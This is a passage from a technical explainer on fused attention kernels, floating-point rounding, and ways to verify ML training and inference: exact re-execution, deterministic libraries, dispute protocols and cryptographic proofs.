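a′ = c a + Σ e^(s − m′) v

The sums on the right cover only the new tile. Multiplying an old term by c gives e^(m − m′) × e^(s − m) = e^(s − m′), the same term the kernel would have computed if it had used the new maximum from the start. After the last tile, the output is a / ℓ.

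Suppose a query has four keys in two tiles. The scores are 0 and ln 2 in the first tile, and ln 4 and 0 in the second. To keep the example short, each value is a single number: 8, 4, 2 and 16. (In a real model, each value and each partial output is a list of perhaps 128 numbers.)

In the first tile, the maximum is ln 2, so the two exponentials are 1/2 and 1. The sum is 1.5, and the partial output is 1/2 × 8 + 1 × 4 = 8.

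The second tile raises the maximum to ln 4, so c = e^(ln 2 − ln 4) = 1/2. Multiplying by c reduces the old sum to 0.75 and the old partial output to 4. The new exponentials are 1 and 1/4, which add 1.25 to the sum and 1 × 2 + 1/4 × 16 = 6 to the output.

| | After tile 1 | After tile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Running maximum m | ln 2 | ln 4 |
| Running sum ℓ | 1.5 | 2 |
| Partial output a | 8 | 10 |

The result is 10 / 2 = 5. The ordinary formula gives the same result, since the exponentials of the four scores are 1, 2, 4 and 1, and (8 + 8 + 8 + 16) / 8 = 5.

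*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) prints the update with the partial output divided by c instead of multiplied by it. This must be a misprint, since dividing would give 11 here.

The full score matrix never exists all at once. FlashAttention-2 typically uses tiles of 64 or 128 queries by 64 or 128 keys. With 128×128 tiles, the example of 8,192 tokens and 32 heads has 131,072 score tiles. If each of an A100's 108 SMs works on one tile at a time, less than 0.1% of the scores exist at once, and each SM replaces one tile's scores with the next's. Even one head's scores, at 128 MiB, wouldn't fit in the A100's shared memory, which totals about 20 MB across all its SMs.

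The original FlashAttention wrote its partial outputs, maxima and sums to main memory after each tile and then overwrote them. FlashAttention-2 keeps them on the chip and writes only the finished output and, for training, one extra number per query.

### Recomputing the scores in the backward pass

Training needs the attention weights again, because the gradients for the queries, keys and values all depend on them. An unfused program keeps the weights in main memory after the forward pass. FlashAttention-2 keeps only the log-sum-exp of each query's scores,

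L = m + ln ℓ,

and recomputes the rest. The backward kernel loads a tile of queries and a tile of keys, multiplies them to get the scores, and calculates each weight as e^(s − L). This equals e^(s − m) / ℓ, the usual formula. In the example, L = ln 4 + ln 2 = ln 8, so the first key's weight is e^(0 − ln 8) = 1/8.

For 8,192 tokens and 32 heads, the saved numbers take 1 MiB in FP32, compared with 4 GiB for the weights. Recomputing the scores adds a fifth matrix product to the four that the backward pass needs anyway, but is still faster than reading the stored weights.

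No step compares the recomputed scores with the originals. If the backward kernel rounds differently from the forward kernel, it uses slightly different weights, and their sum may be further from 1.

### How fusion changes the bits

Storing a value in a small format rounds it, so a kernel that doesn't store the value may skip the rounding. Suppose one entry of a matrix product is 16 × 16 + 1 × 1 = 257, and the next operation subtracts 256. An unfused program stores the 257 in BF16, where the nearest numbers are 256 and 258. Since 257 is halfway between them, it rounds to 256, whose last bit is 0, and the subtraction gives 0. A fused kernel keeps 257 in an FP32 register and gets 1.

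The fused answer is more accurate here, which is common. *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) compared two fused kernels with an FP32 reference in 20 configurations. The unfused PyTorch version had errors above 1% in 4.5% to 11% of its outputs, while neither fused kernel had any that large.

Some programs need the rounding, however. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat et al., 2026) describes a case on Google's TPUs, AI processors with their own compiler, XLA. The program converted each number x to FP16 and back, then subtracted the result from x to find the rounding error, which some low-precision training methods use. The compiler kept x in a 32-bit register and skipped both conversions, so the fused kernel computed x − x. All 131,072 results were zero, whereas at least 93.7% were nonzero on the reference platform.

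When kernel fusion changes a value, the change is usually one unit in the last place. Lu and colleagues fused a multiplication with the addition after it, which removed the BF16 rounding between them. Of 75,776 outputs, 18.4% differed from PyTorch's by one unit. In a model that runs its layers in a loop, such a difference passes through 96 layer applications per token. Their first fused kernels changed some answers to school mathematics problems.

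Fusion can also regroup sums. The running softmax adds exponentials one tile at a time and rounds again whenever it rescales the total. The rescaling factor in the example was exactly 1/2, so it added no rounding error, but most factors aren't powers of two. Changing the tile width can therefore change the output's last bits even if every score is identical.

When a multiplication and an addition are in the same kernel, the compiler can merge them into a fused multiply-add. NVIDIA gives an FP32 example with A = 1 + 2⁻²³ and B = −(1 + 2⁻²²). The exact value of A × A + B is 2⁻⁴⁶. A fused multiply-add returns this value, but a separate multiplication rounds A × A to 1 + 2⁻²², so the addition gives 0.

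The extra accuracy can cause errors when a program computes the same product twice and expects them to cancel. A post on PyTorch's developer forum, *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, gives a function that multiplies x by a scale, subtracts the same product, and takes the exponential. The result should be e⁰ = 1, but the compiled version can return infinity.

For example, let x and the scale both be 100,005. Their exact product is 10,001,000,025, which FP32 rounds to 10,001,000,448. If the compiler rounds the first copy of the product but merges the second into a fused multiply-add, the difference between them is 423 instead of 0, and e⁴²³ overflows.

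Softmax is vulnerable to this because it subtracts the largest score from every score, including itself. The post recommends turning off fused multiply-add for most kernels, but notes that other missing roundings can still cause large errors. A reply argues that the fault lies in code that relies on exact cancellation. Programmers can prevent merging with a compiler flag or with special multiply and add functions, which NVIDIA guarantees the compiler will not merge. Donaghy and colleagues used both approaches in their reproducible training library because compilers for different processors merge different operations.

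### When the same code compiles to different kernels

Programmers write some fused kernels by hand, but compilers generate many others. PyTorch normally runs a model one operation at a time, in what is called eager mode. Its torch.compile function instead groups operations into fused kernels, using rules based on tensor shapes and expected speed.

These rules change between versions. PyTorch 2.11 delayed fixing the memory layout of some tables in one tuning mode to allow more fusion. According to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.12.0* release notes, the delay caused failures, so PyTorch 2.12 went back to fixing the layout immediately. The same model code can therefore get different fused kernels in the two versions.

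A value's precision can also depend on which of a compiler's backends generates the code. In *Inconsistent precision between PyTorch's built-in backends for the same device*, a user found a matrix product that ran in FP32 in eager mode and with one backend, but in FP16 with another.

Shapes also matter because programmers often recompile kernels for the exact shapes the kernels will process, as Vedadi Gargary and colleagues note. The software may also choose between fused and separate kernels at run time. The engine by Lu and colleagues uses its fused kernels for ordinary calls only if the calls have more than 256 rows, so a long piece of a prompt can go through fused kernels while a short one goes through separate kernels. The order in which PyTorch's own averaging kernel adds values also depends partly on the number of rows.

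In *Inconsistent Results with torch.compile on Identical Environments and GPUs*, a user reports that an image model gave identical BF16 images on different machines until they turned on compilation. The report doesn't identify the cause, but autotuning that picks different kernels on each machine would produce the same symptom.

A new fusion can also expose a bug unrelated to rounding. After an update, Google's compiler fused a convolution with the sum that followed it, and one customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100. The fused loop visited some output tiles twice and overwrote their partial sums instead of adding to them. Cano and colleagues had found the bug in automated tests a few days earlier but had not yet fixed it.

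### What a verifier can no longer observe

With unfused attention, a provider can save the scores or publish a hash of them (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit does), and a verifier can recompute them and compare. Fused attention doesn't store the score matrix, so there is nothing to hash. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues hash all of a kernel's main memory after each run, but for fused attention this would cover only the inputs, the output and perhaps L.

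The scores can't be recovered from the output either, because many different score matrices give the same output. If a faulty kernel added ln 2 to all four scores in the earlier example, every exponential would double. The weights and the output of 5 would stay the same, but L would rise from ln 8 to ln 16. If the backward kernel then recomputed the scores without the fault, its weights would all be half their correct size. A test of the forward output would pass, but training would use wrong gradients.

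Adding code to inspect a value can change the kernel. Cano and colleagues say the usual approach on TPUs is to insert a barrier that forces the compiler to write the value to main memory. The barrier splits the fused kernel in two, which changes its tiles, data transfers and register use, and the bug under investigation often disappears. PyTorch 2.10 added a print operation that doesn't split or reorder the compiled program, but the value still has to leave the kernel to be printed, so printing it may affect what the compiler can fuse.

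The problem is older than GPUs. Some earlier Intel-compatible processors calculated in 80-bit registers and rounded a number only when they stored it in memory, so a result could depend on whether the compiler kept an intermediate value in a register.

A verifier can examine intermediate values by running the operations separately, but this is a different computation, and its values can differ from those in the fused kernel. In the earlier BF16 example, the unfused run stores 256 where the fused kernel used 257. When Google's engineers split the kernel that had computed x − x, the program wrote the converted numbers to memory in 16 bits, which restored the rounding. The results then matched the reference bit for bit, so the unfused test could not reproduce the fault.

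### Ways to check a fused kernel

A verifier who has the queries and keys can recompute any part of the score matrix. A 128×128 tile with head size 128 takes only about 4 million operations, and the verifier can discard each tile after using it. But there are no stored original scores to compare with the recomputed ones, so the recomputed scores are useful mainly for predicting the output. They exactly match the kernel's scores only if the verifier reproduces the kernel's rounding and order of addition.

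A verifier can obtain a fused kernel's intermediate values much more easily if the kernel keeps every rounding of the unfused version. Lu and colleagues achieved this with "rounding fences", machine instructions that each round a number once and that the compiler can't remove or merge with another operation. They also copied PyTorch's order of addition. Their fused kernels for normalization, position encoding and activation then matched PyTorch bit for bit on the hardware and software they tested, and all 1,014 requests in one comparison gave identical text. A verifier could run the unfused version of such a kernel and read intermediate values that the fused one also used.

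The fused kernels kept the roundings and still raised Ouro's throughput by 11% to 59% when it handled one request at a time. A version that allowed rounding differences was no faster. *Libtt* (2026), a compiler for Tenstorrent's AI processors, also has several fused kernels that reproduce every rounding step. PyTorch's emulate_precision_casts setting restores roundings that fusion would otherwise remove. *Enable emulate_precision_casts for mobilenetv2_100* turned on this PyTorch setting for an image model whose compiled FP16 training had failed an accuracy test on an AMD GPU.

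Making the fused kernel copy the roundings of an unfused reference would be harder for FlashAttention. FlashAttention rescales partial sums as it works through the tiles, while an ordinary softmax never does, so the reference has no corresponding roundings to copy. To match, the reference would have to process the same tiles in the same order.

The kernel could also write a small summary of its intermediate values as an extra output. L is already such a summary, and it would expose the kernel that added ln 2 to every score. For each table of numbers, Cano and colleagues record the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, which take 16 bytes in total. They save the full table only near the point where a run first departs from the reference. These statistics can reveal overflow or a large drift, but they don't change if two entries are swapped.

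The summary should be part of the kernel that the provider normally runs, because adding it only for an audit could change the kernel. A dishonest provider can report any numbers, so the verifier still has to recompute the summary, or at least a sample of it.

Google can also inspect a kernel without changing it. Its debugging system halts the processor at the start of the fused kernel, steps through the original machine code, and reads each intermediate value from the registers. Cano and colleagues used this system to confirm that the two conversions had left x unrounded. It works well for engineers who control the hardware, but a customer would have to trust the provider to report the register values honestly.

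The simplest choice is to verify only the fused kernel's inputs and outputs and make no claim about the values in between. This is enough for exact re-execution, because a deterministic kernel returns the same output for the same inputs, whether or not its intermediate scores are visible. It also suits proofs, as in TorchLean, a system that connects neural networks to the Lean proof checker. Its documentation, *GPU and CUDA Boundaries*, describes a specification of fused attention that is proved in Lean to equal ordinary attention. The GPU kernel itself is trusted and tested, but not proved correct.

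Outputs can sometimes reveal how a kernel rounded internally. *ForgeMegakernel* (2026) tests whether kernels written by AI agents keep intermediate values in FP32, as required, or round them to BF16. An ordinary error limit can miss this, because the allowed error is about ten times the BF16 rounding step. The test calculates one reference output A with the required precision and another, A′, with the extra rounding. It then compares the kernel's output K with both:

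α = ⟨K − A, d⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩, where d = A′ − A.

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If the kernel added the extra rounding, K is close to A′ and α is close to 1. If it didn't, α is close to 0. The kernel passes if α is 0.5 or below. For example, let d = (0.004, −0.002). A kernel whose error K − A is also (0.004, −0.002) gets α = 1. A kernel whose error is (0.001, 0.002) gets α = 0, because that error doesn't follow the pattern of the rounding. The test can't be used if the two references are identical, and it can detect only a rounding that its designers thought to look for.

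Checking inputs and outputs becomes less informative as kernels grow, because the verifier can tell which kernel produced a wrong result but not which operation inside it caused the error. In Google's sample of production programs, fused kernels with a matrix product contained up to about 700 operations, and those without one contained up to 5,900. The unfused version of Ouro leaves thousands of results per token in main memory, at least until later kernels overwrite them, while a mega-kernel may leave only the final output to check.

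## Verifying a run by exact re-execution

Exact re-execution verifies a run by repeating it and checking that the output is identical bit for bit. The provider publishes a hash of its output, and the checker hashes the repeated output. If the hashes match, the outputs are almost certainly identical. If they don't, the checker can't tell how much the outputs differ, because changing a single bit alters the hash as much as changing the whole output.

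Exact re-execution works only if an honest repeat always matches the original run. Both sides have to fix everything that can change the bits: the order of every sum, the kernels, the batch size, the caches and the number of GPUs. They also have to fix the input. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes tests in which the prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserted the current date. When a set of runs continued past midnight, the changed date made up to 37.6% of the problems appear to diverge between GPUs.

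### Using the same GPU architecture

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that restricts each request to one GPU architecture. The request names that architecture, the exact software package, the driver version, the decoding rule and the random seed. The operator signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the output, and publishes encrypted copies of both. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result. If someone does, a committee of verifiers repeats the request inside trusted execution environments (protected parts of a processor that keep the customer's text private) and votes on whether the bytes match. The operator loses a deposit if fewer than two thirds of the votes support it.

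In 10,000 runs on two H100 servers, every hash of the logits and tokens matched. Changing the batch size by 20% made no difference. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100, even though the logits differed by only about 10⁻⁷. The deterministic kernels added about 1.8% to the running time. The team traced some of the variation during testing to faulty memory, and now requires operators to switch on error correction.

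Prefix caching may still prevent EigenAI from reproducing a run exactly. EigenAI builds on llama.cpp, whose answers in Patodiya's tests depended on the contents of its prefix cache. An EigenAI request doesn't specify those contents, so for exact re-execution the software package has to turn prefix caching off or start every request with an empty cache.

The deposit should make cheating unprofitable. If cheating earns the operator G, a challenge comes with probability π, and a caught operator loses S, the expected gain is

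(1 − π)G − πS,

which is negative when π > G / (G + S). With a gain of $1 and a deposit of $99, challenging more than 1% of requests is enough. One honest verifier can detect a wrong output, but a correct verdict requires honest verifiers to hold at least two thirds of the voting stake.

The main restriction is that every verifier needs the same kind of GPU. Software emulation could remove this restriction. Cankaya (2026) predicts the exact outputs of L40, L40S, A100 and H100 GPUs in software, and Hawkeye does the same for single matrix products, though slowly.

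### RepOps and its rules

RepOps is a library from Gensyn, a company that wants to build a market where strangers sell each other computing power. Buyers there can't insist on one GPU model, so RepOps changes the arithmetic so that CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs all return the same bits. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn describe the rules it follows.

RepOps adds the terms of every sum in one fixed order. In a matrix product, it can compute the output entries in parallel, but it computes each entry as a single running sum along the inner dimension K. Splitting that sum into parts is sometimes more accurate, but the fixed order lets a checker reproduce the result exactly.

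RepOps never merges a multiplication with the addition that follows it, so it always rounds twice. Always merging them would work just as well if every processor did so.

RepOps sets subnormal inputs and results to zero on every processor, as Apple's GPUs do, so that all processors match the least capable one.

RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position. The millionth weight of a new model therefore gets the same starting value whether one thread or ten thousand initialize the weights. An ordinary generator updates an internal state with each draw, so the number a thread receives depends on how the GPU divides the work.

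Even division can give different results on a CPU and a GPU. When a program divides a table of numbers by an integer, a CPU rounds the exact quotient, while CUDA multiplies by a rounded reciprocal. With three decimal digits, 2 / 3 rounds to 0.667, but 2 × 0.333 is 0.666. To avoid this mismatch, Gensyn's training code multiplies by the same precomputed reciprocal on every machine.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of an early version of RepOps that supported only FP32 and a single GPU. The table shows how much longer this version took than ordinary PyTorch.

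| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

With RepOps, large matrix products took about 35% longer than with PyTorch in FP32 on a T4, and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090. For matrices of size 256, the overhead was around 200%, because RepOps computes each output entry as one sequential sum and a small output has too few entries to keep the GPU busy. DistilBERT has the same problem, and it also uses several operations that the researchers had not optimized. Most people run language models in 16-bit formats on tensor cores, which is much faster than FP32, so switching to RepOps would slow them down by more than these percentages.

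### Matching results across NVIDIA generations

ReproFuse, the system presented in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, makes vLLM's results agree across different GPUs. Unlike Gensyn's system, it always uses fused multiply-add. It runs these operations on the GPU's ordinary FP32 units, whose results IEEE 754 specifies exactly, and avoids tensor cores and autotuning. When it splits a sum along K, the number of pieces depends only on K, and a second kernel adds the pieces in order. Adding them in order was about 4% faster than using atomic adds, which gave 50 different results in 50 runs for most combinations of shape and GPU.

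ReproFuse reads weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 in registers. LayerCast first writes an FP32 copy to main memory, so it has to read twice as many bytes. Across three GPUs, three models and four benchmarks, ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Giving up tensor cores still makes it much slower than it could be. With TF32, a reduced-precision tensor-core format, the same kernels ran 2.4 times faster when generating tokens and 5.6 times faster when processing prompts.

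In the earlier comparison with cuBLAS, ReproFuse's kernels gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100. With ordinary BF16 kernels, these GPUs produced different texts for 31% to 100% of problems. With ReproFuse, all the texts matched in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and only one problem differed in the twelfth. That difference came from attention, which ReproFuse runs with vLLM's usual kernels.

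Even when two GPUs produce the same text, their logits can differ. Logits from the A100 and L40S were bit-identical at 98.4% of token positions, but those from the H100 matched them at only 9.6%. A checker with a different GPU could therefore verify a run by comparing tokens, but usually not by comparing hashes of the logits.

The researchers also found that the share of tokens whose top two logits lie within a small distance of each other is roughly proportional to that distance. Using higher precision to make rounding errors ten times smaller therefore makes changed tokens about ten times rarer, but only exact agreement rules them out.

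### Recording how the trainer rounded

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that allows small differences between GPUs' results and then corrects them. The trainer and the auditor both compute each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and round its output to FP32. Differences between GPUs begin in the last bits of the 64-bit value, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when the two values lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

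For simplicity, suppose the trainer and the auditor both round to whole numbers. The trainer computes 2.4999 and rounds down to 2. The auditor computes 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. If the trainer recorded the rounding direction as "down", the auditor can change the 3 to a 2.

But the auditor can't always round in the recorded direction. If the trainer computed 3.0001 and the auditor computed 2.9999, both values would round to 3, but following a record of "down" would make the auditor round to 2. The trainer therefore records a direction only if its value is more than a threshold away from the number it rounds to, and otherwise records "ignore".

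Each log entry has one of three possible values, so five entries fit into a byte. After compression, the log for one training step took about 20 megabytes for the language model GPT-2 and 96 megabytes for the image model ResNet-50. The auditor used only about 20 to 25 entries per step, but the trainer cannot know which ones. Runs on three different NVIDIA GPUs ended with identical weights. The method slowed the trainer by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

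Arun and colleagues object that the differences between GPUs are not guaranteed to stay within the extra bits. The method also needs a format more precise than the one the client wants, whereas RepOps can fix the order of a sum in any format that its processors handle the same way.

A dishonest trainer could also falsify the log. Where the auditor's value is close to a rounding boundary, the auditor accepts either rounding direction, so n such values give the trainer a choice of 2ⁿ models. Srivastava and colleagues consider this set limited because n is small. That seems too optimistic for long runs, since 20 choices per step make 20,000 over a thousand steps. However, each choice changes a number only in its last bit, and the trainer still has to use the declared data and settings. Nobody has worked out what a trainer could achieve this way.

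### Finding the first disagreement

Repeating an entire training run takes as much computation as the original. Arun and colleagues designed RepOps for Verde, a dispute procedure that lets a client with little computing power decide which of two providers is wrong. The client gives both providers the same job and accepts the result if their final hashes match. Otherwise, a referee looks for the first place where the two computations differ.

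Suppose the job has 8,000 training steps.

1. Each provider sends the hashes of 20 checkpoints, one for every 400 steps. The hashes agree at step 2,800 and differ at step 3,200.
2. Both providers rerun those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20. The hashes agree at step 2,960 and differ at step 2,980.
3. Both rerun those 20 steps and hash each one. The first difference comes after step 2,971.
4. Both repeat step 2,971 and send a hash for every operator in it, including those of the backward pass and the optimizer. The referee finds the first hash that differs.

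Each provider has rerun 421 steps, about 5% of the job. The operator's hash covers its type, its connections, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The providers now reveal these details, and what the referee does next depends on which details differ.

- If the type or connections differ, the referee compares them with the model that the client specified.
- If an input differs, the referee traces it to its source. This is either the starting checkpoint or an earlier operator, and the providers have already agreed on both, so only one version of the input can fit.
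- If only the output differs, the referee recomputes the operator.

A provider can't invent new operator hashes during the dispute because the checkpoint hash is the root of a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes in pairs until one remains.

Recomputing one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, so the client can act as referee. According to *Verde*, Gensyn's announcement of the system, a jury of verifiers or a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) could also be the referee. A smart contract would need more work, since Ethereum's virtual machine has no floating-point arithmetic.

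Fusion limits how precisely the referee can locate an error. If the providers use fused attention, the referee has to recompute the whole attention operator.

Verde guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest. If both return the same wrong answer, no dispute begins. The client also pays for at least two complete runs. And the search requires honest providers to agree in every bit, or else the referee may stop at a harmless rounding difference in the first matrix product. (TAO, a system for settling disputes within a tolerance, doesn't require this.)

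### Open-1B: a training run that others can replay

Open-1B, from September 2026, applies exact re-execution to the full training of a language model. Gensyn trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 H100 GPUs in six servers for about a month. Auditors must be able to repeat any step on one ordinary machine, so the result must not depend on the number of GPUs.

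Exact re-execution also requires the data to be in the same order. Data loaders usually supply documents in an order that changes with the size of the cluster. Open-1B instead defines a single sequence of text windows, each 4,097 tokens long, before it divides the work among GPUs. Random number generators with fixed seeds determine which source supplies the next document, as well as the order of files in each source and documents in each file. In a cluster of R GPUs, GPU r then takes every window whose number has remainder r when divided by R. Window 60 goes to GPU 12 if there are 48 GPUs and to GPU 4 if there are eight, but it belongs to the same training step in both cases.

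Each step also adds up gradients from all the GPUs. NVIDIA's communication library chooses an order that depends on the layout of the cluster, and a single machine could match its sums only to within about 10⁻¹¹. Gensyn replaced this with an order that has three levels. For most of the run it worked like this:

1. Each GPU adds the gradients from its own six groups of four windows, one group after another.
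2. The eight GPUs of a server exchange pieces of their gradients, so that each GPU holds all eight versions of one piece. It adds them in order, from GPU 0 to GPU 7.
3. The six servers combine their results s₀ to s₅ as ((s₀ + s₁) + (s₂ + s₃)) + (s₄ + s₅).

An auditor's machine repeats the computation of each of the 48 GPUs in turn and adds the gradients in the same order as the original run. It can combine two finished blocks of equal size immediately, so it never has to store all the servers' results at once.

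Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as the sum doesn't overflow, and Open-1B uses it for the largest matrix products. It rounds the weights and activations of its linear layers to 8-bit integers, and tensor cores add their products as 32-bit integers, which can hold the sum of about 131,000 such products. The kernels can therefore use tensor cores without the rounding that differs between GPU generations. FlashAttention by default accumulates the query gradient with atomic additions, whose order can vary between runs. Open-1B's attention kernel accumulates it in 64-bit fixed-point numbers, so the order doesn't affect the result.

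In Open-1B's 8-bit training, the spacing between the integer levels was at first a trainable parameter, like a weight. After about 2,000 steps, the spacing had drifted so far that rounding errors swamped the weights, and the gradients of the first block exploded. The team now recalculates the spacing from the current weights at every step, which takes about 2% of the training time. Open-1B's final loss was about 2.6, roughly 0.2 higher than with the same recipe in ordinary BF16 PyTorch.

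The table gives training speed in tokens per second, without hashing.

| Servers | PyTorch, BF16 | RepOps, BF16 | RepOps, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 |
| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 | 82,700 |
| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 | 159,700 |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 |

On one server, reproducible BF16 training was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch, and the 8-bit version was 6.8 times slower. Both slowdowns are far larger than the 67% slowdown that Arun and colleagues measured for a model of similar size, probably because the new baseline uses compiled BF16 code on tensor cores. With six servers, the gap for the 8-bit version narrowed to 5.2 times, mostly because the slow network reduced PyTorch's speed.

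Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown at about fivefold relative to optimized PyTorch, but this excludes the hashing, which produces the values auditors compare. Hashing the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state takes about 6 seconds per step and reduces the speed on six servers to 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Moving this work from the CPU to the GPU should recover most of the speed lost to hashing.

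The slowdown also lowered the quality of the model, Open-1B, because Gensyn trained it on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo scores 31.9.

Gensyn published the data, the training code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Its audit program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers, and x86 and ARM CPUs. At the single-server speed in the table, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and 2.4 years to replay the whole run. Consumer hardware would take longer. Gensyn therefore hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps. A step between two checkpoints presumably takes more work, because the auditor must first replay the steps since the previous checkpoint.

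### What a matching hash shows

If the hashes of a step match, the declared code turned the declared weights and data into the declared new weights. The auditor doesn't have to trust Gensyn's cluster, and secretly added training examples would have changed the hash.

The match doesn't show that the declared data were good. About 80% of the tokens come from web pages, and a poisoned page in the published dataset would pass every audit. An auditor can also have access to hundreds of millions of documents without knowing what the model learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore overstate what a replay can do when they argue that an auditor can at least be certain which biases may be present.

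A match on re-execution doesn't show that the code is correct. During development, the 8-bit backward pass of attention returned zero gradients for the queries, and a replay would have reproduced those zeros exactly. A replay would also reproduce the effects of any bug in RepOps, which is proprietary.

Partial audits can also miss tampering. If a trainer tampered with one of the 80,957 steps and auditors replayed 1,000 at random, the auditors would have a 1.2% chance of catching it. They therefore need to replay nearly every step to rule out a backdoor.

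### Cryptographic proofs of inference

To re-execute a run, a checker needs the weights and enough computing power. A cryptographic proof removes both requirements. The provider does extra work once to produce the proof, and anyone can check it later.

Proofs, like re-execution, need one fixed function. They establish relations between integers, whereas the result of floating-point inference depends on the kernel and the batch. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore defines an integer version of a language model in which the inputs determine every rounding and sampling decision. The provider has to serve this version to customers, because the proof does not cover the original.

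Sable's proofs calculate with remainders after division by a prime p of about 2³¹, which is fast on a GPU but could let a dishonest provider forge results. If p were 7, the provider could claim that 3 × 3 = 2, since 9 and 2 leave the same remainder. Sable prevents this by proving bounds that keep both sides of every equation below p.

Sable uses the sumcheck protocol, which lets the checker verify the provider's sums without repeating them. Suppose, for example, that the provider claims the sum of a polynomial g(x, y) over the four cases where x and y are 0 or 1 is S.

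1. The provider sends a polynomial in one variable, h(x), and claims that it equals g(x, 0) + g(x, 1).
2. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = S and picks a random number r.
3. The provider now has to prove that g(r, 0) + g(r, 1) = h(r), which has one variable fewer.

After the last variable, the checker needs only one value of g at a random point. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds. If S is wrong, the provider has to send a wrong h. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a random r almost always exposes the error.

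On one GPU, Sable proved a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 megabytes, and one CPU core can check it in 19 seconds. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. Early in 2025, Arun and colleagues had put the overhead of cryptographic proofs at 10,000 times or more.

The integer model is somewhat less accurate. Its most likely token matched the BF16 model's at 86.3% of positions. But for two Qwen3 models, scores on two standard benchmarks stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model, so the system currently suits open models.

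FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, keeps the weights hidden. It proves 1,024-token windows of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens per second on an H100. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the window, so a batch of 24 windows takes about 220 seconds to check 24 tokens. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling.

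Without a GPU, proofs are slow even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small on 32 CPU threads, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 57.1 tokens per minute for a model with 270 million parameters.

Proofs of training are much further from being practical. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which works towards them, took 41 to 59 seconds to prove a forward pass of 512 tokens through models with slightly more than a billion parameters, and softmax took more than half of that time. A typical Open-1B step processes 4.7 million tokens. At 41 seconds per 512 tokens, proving the forward pass of that step would take more than four days, whereas an H100 could replay the entire step in about 15 minutes.

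## Verifying a run within a tolerance

A verifier that can't reproduce a provider's exact bits can still accept any result close enough to its own. The provider can then use any GPU, batch size and kernels. Choosing the tolerance is hard because one that is too tight fails honest providers over rounding differences, while one that is too loose lets a dishonest provider serve a cheaper model or alter the answer. A verifier can derive the tolerance from the theory of rounding or set it by measuring how much honest runs differ.

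### A bound that covers every order of summation

For a dot product of two lists x and y of length n, the standard bound is

|computed − exact| ≤ g · Σ|xᵢyᵢ|, with g = nu / (1 − nu),

where u is the unit roundoff and nu must be less than 1.

Each rounding multiplies a result by some 1 + δ, with |δ| ≤ u. The processor rounds each product once, and the product then goes through at most n − 1 additions, so it picks up at most n such factors. Multiplying these factors together gives a number within g of 1. The bound holds for a running sum, split-K or any tree, because no order of summation puts a term through more than n − 1 additions. It also holds with fused multiply-add, which removes a rounding.

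The earlier sum of 1000, 4, 4 and 4 shows this. With three significant decimal digits, u is 0.005 and g is about 0.0204, so the bound allows an error of 20.7. The exact sum is 1012, so the running sum's result of 1000 and the split sum's result of 1010 both pass.

For n = 4096 in FP32, nu is 2¹² × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹², and g is about 0.00024. The bound multiplies g by the sum of the absolute products, which can be much larger than the result, so the tolerance can be a much larger fraction of the result than g. If all 4,096 products have magnitudes near 1 and random signs, the bound allows an error of about 1, while the result is typically around 64, which makes the tolerance about 1.6% of the result. The tolerance doubles if the verifier's reference comes from another GPU in the same format, because the two runs can err in opposite directions.

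Actual errors are usually far smaller than the bound based on g. A balanced tree puts each of the 4,096 products through only 12 additions, which would give a bound about 315 times tighter, but a verifier who doesn't know the order of the additions can't use it. Errors also partly cancel, since some roundings go up and others down. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a probabilistic bound that treats rounding errors as independent and zero on average. This bound replaces g with roughly 4u√n and holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. For n = 4096, 4u√n is about 0.000015, sixteen times tighter than g.

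### Bounds for tensor cores

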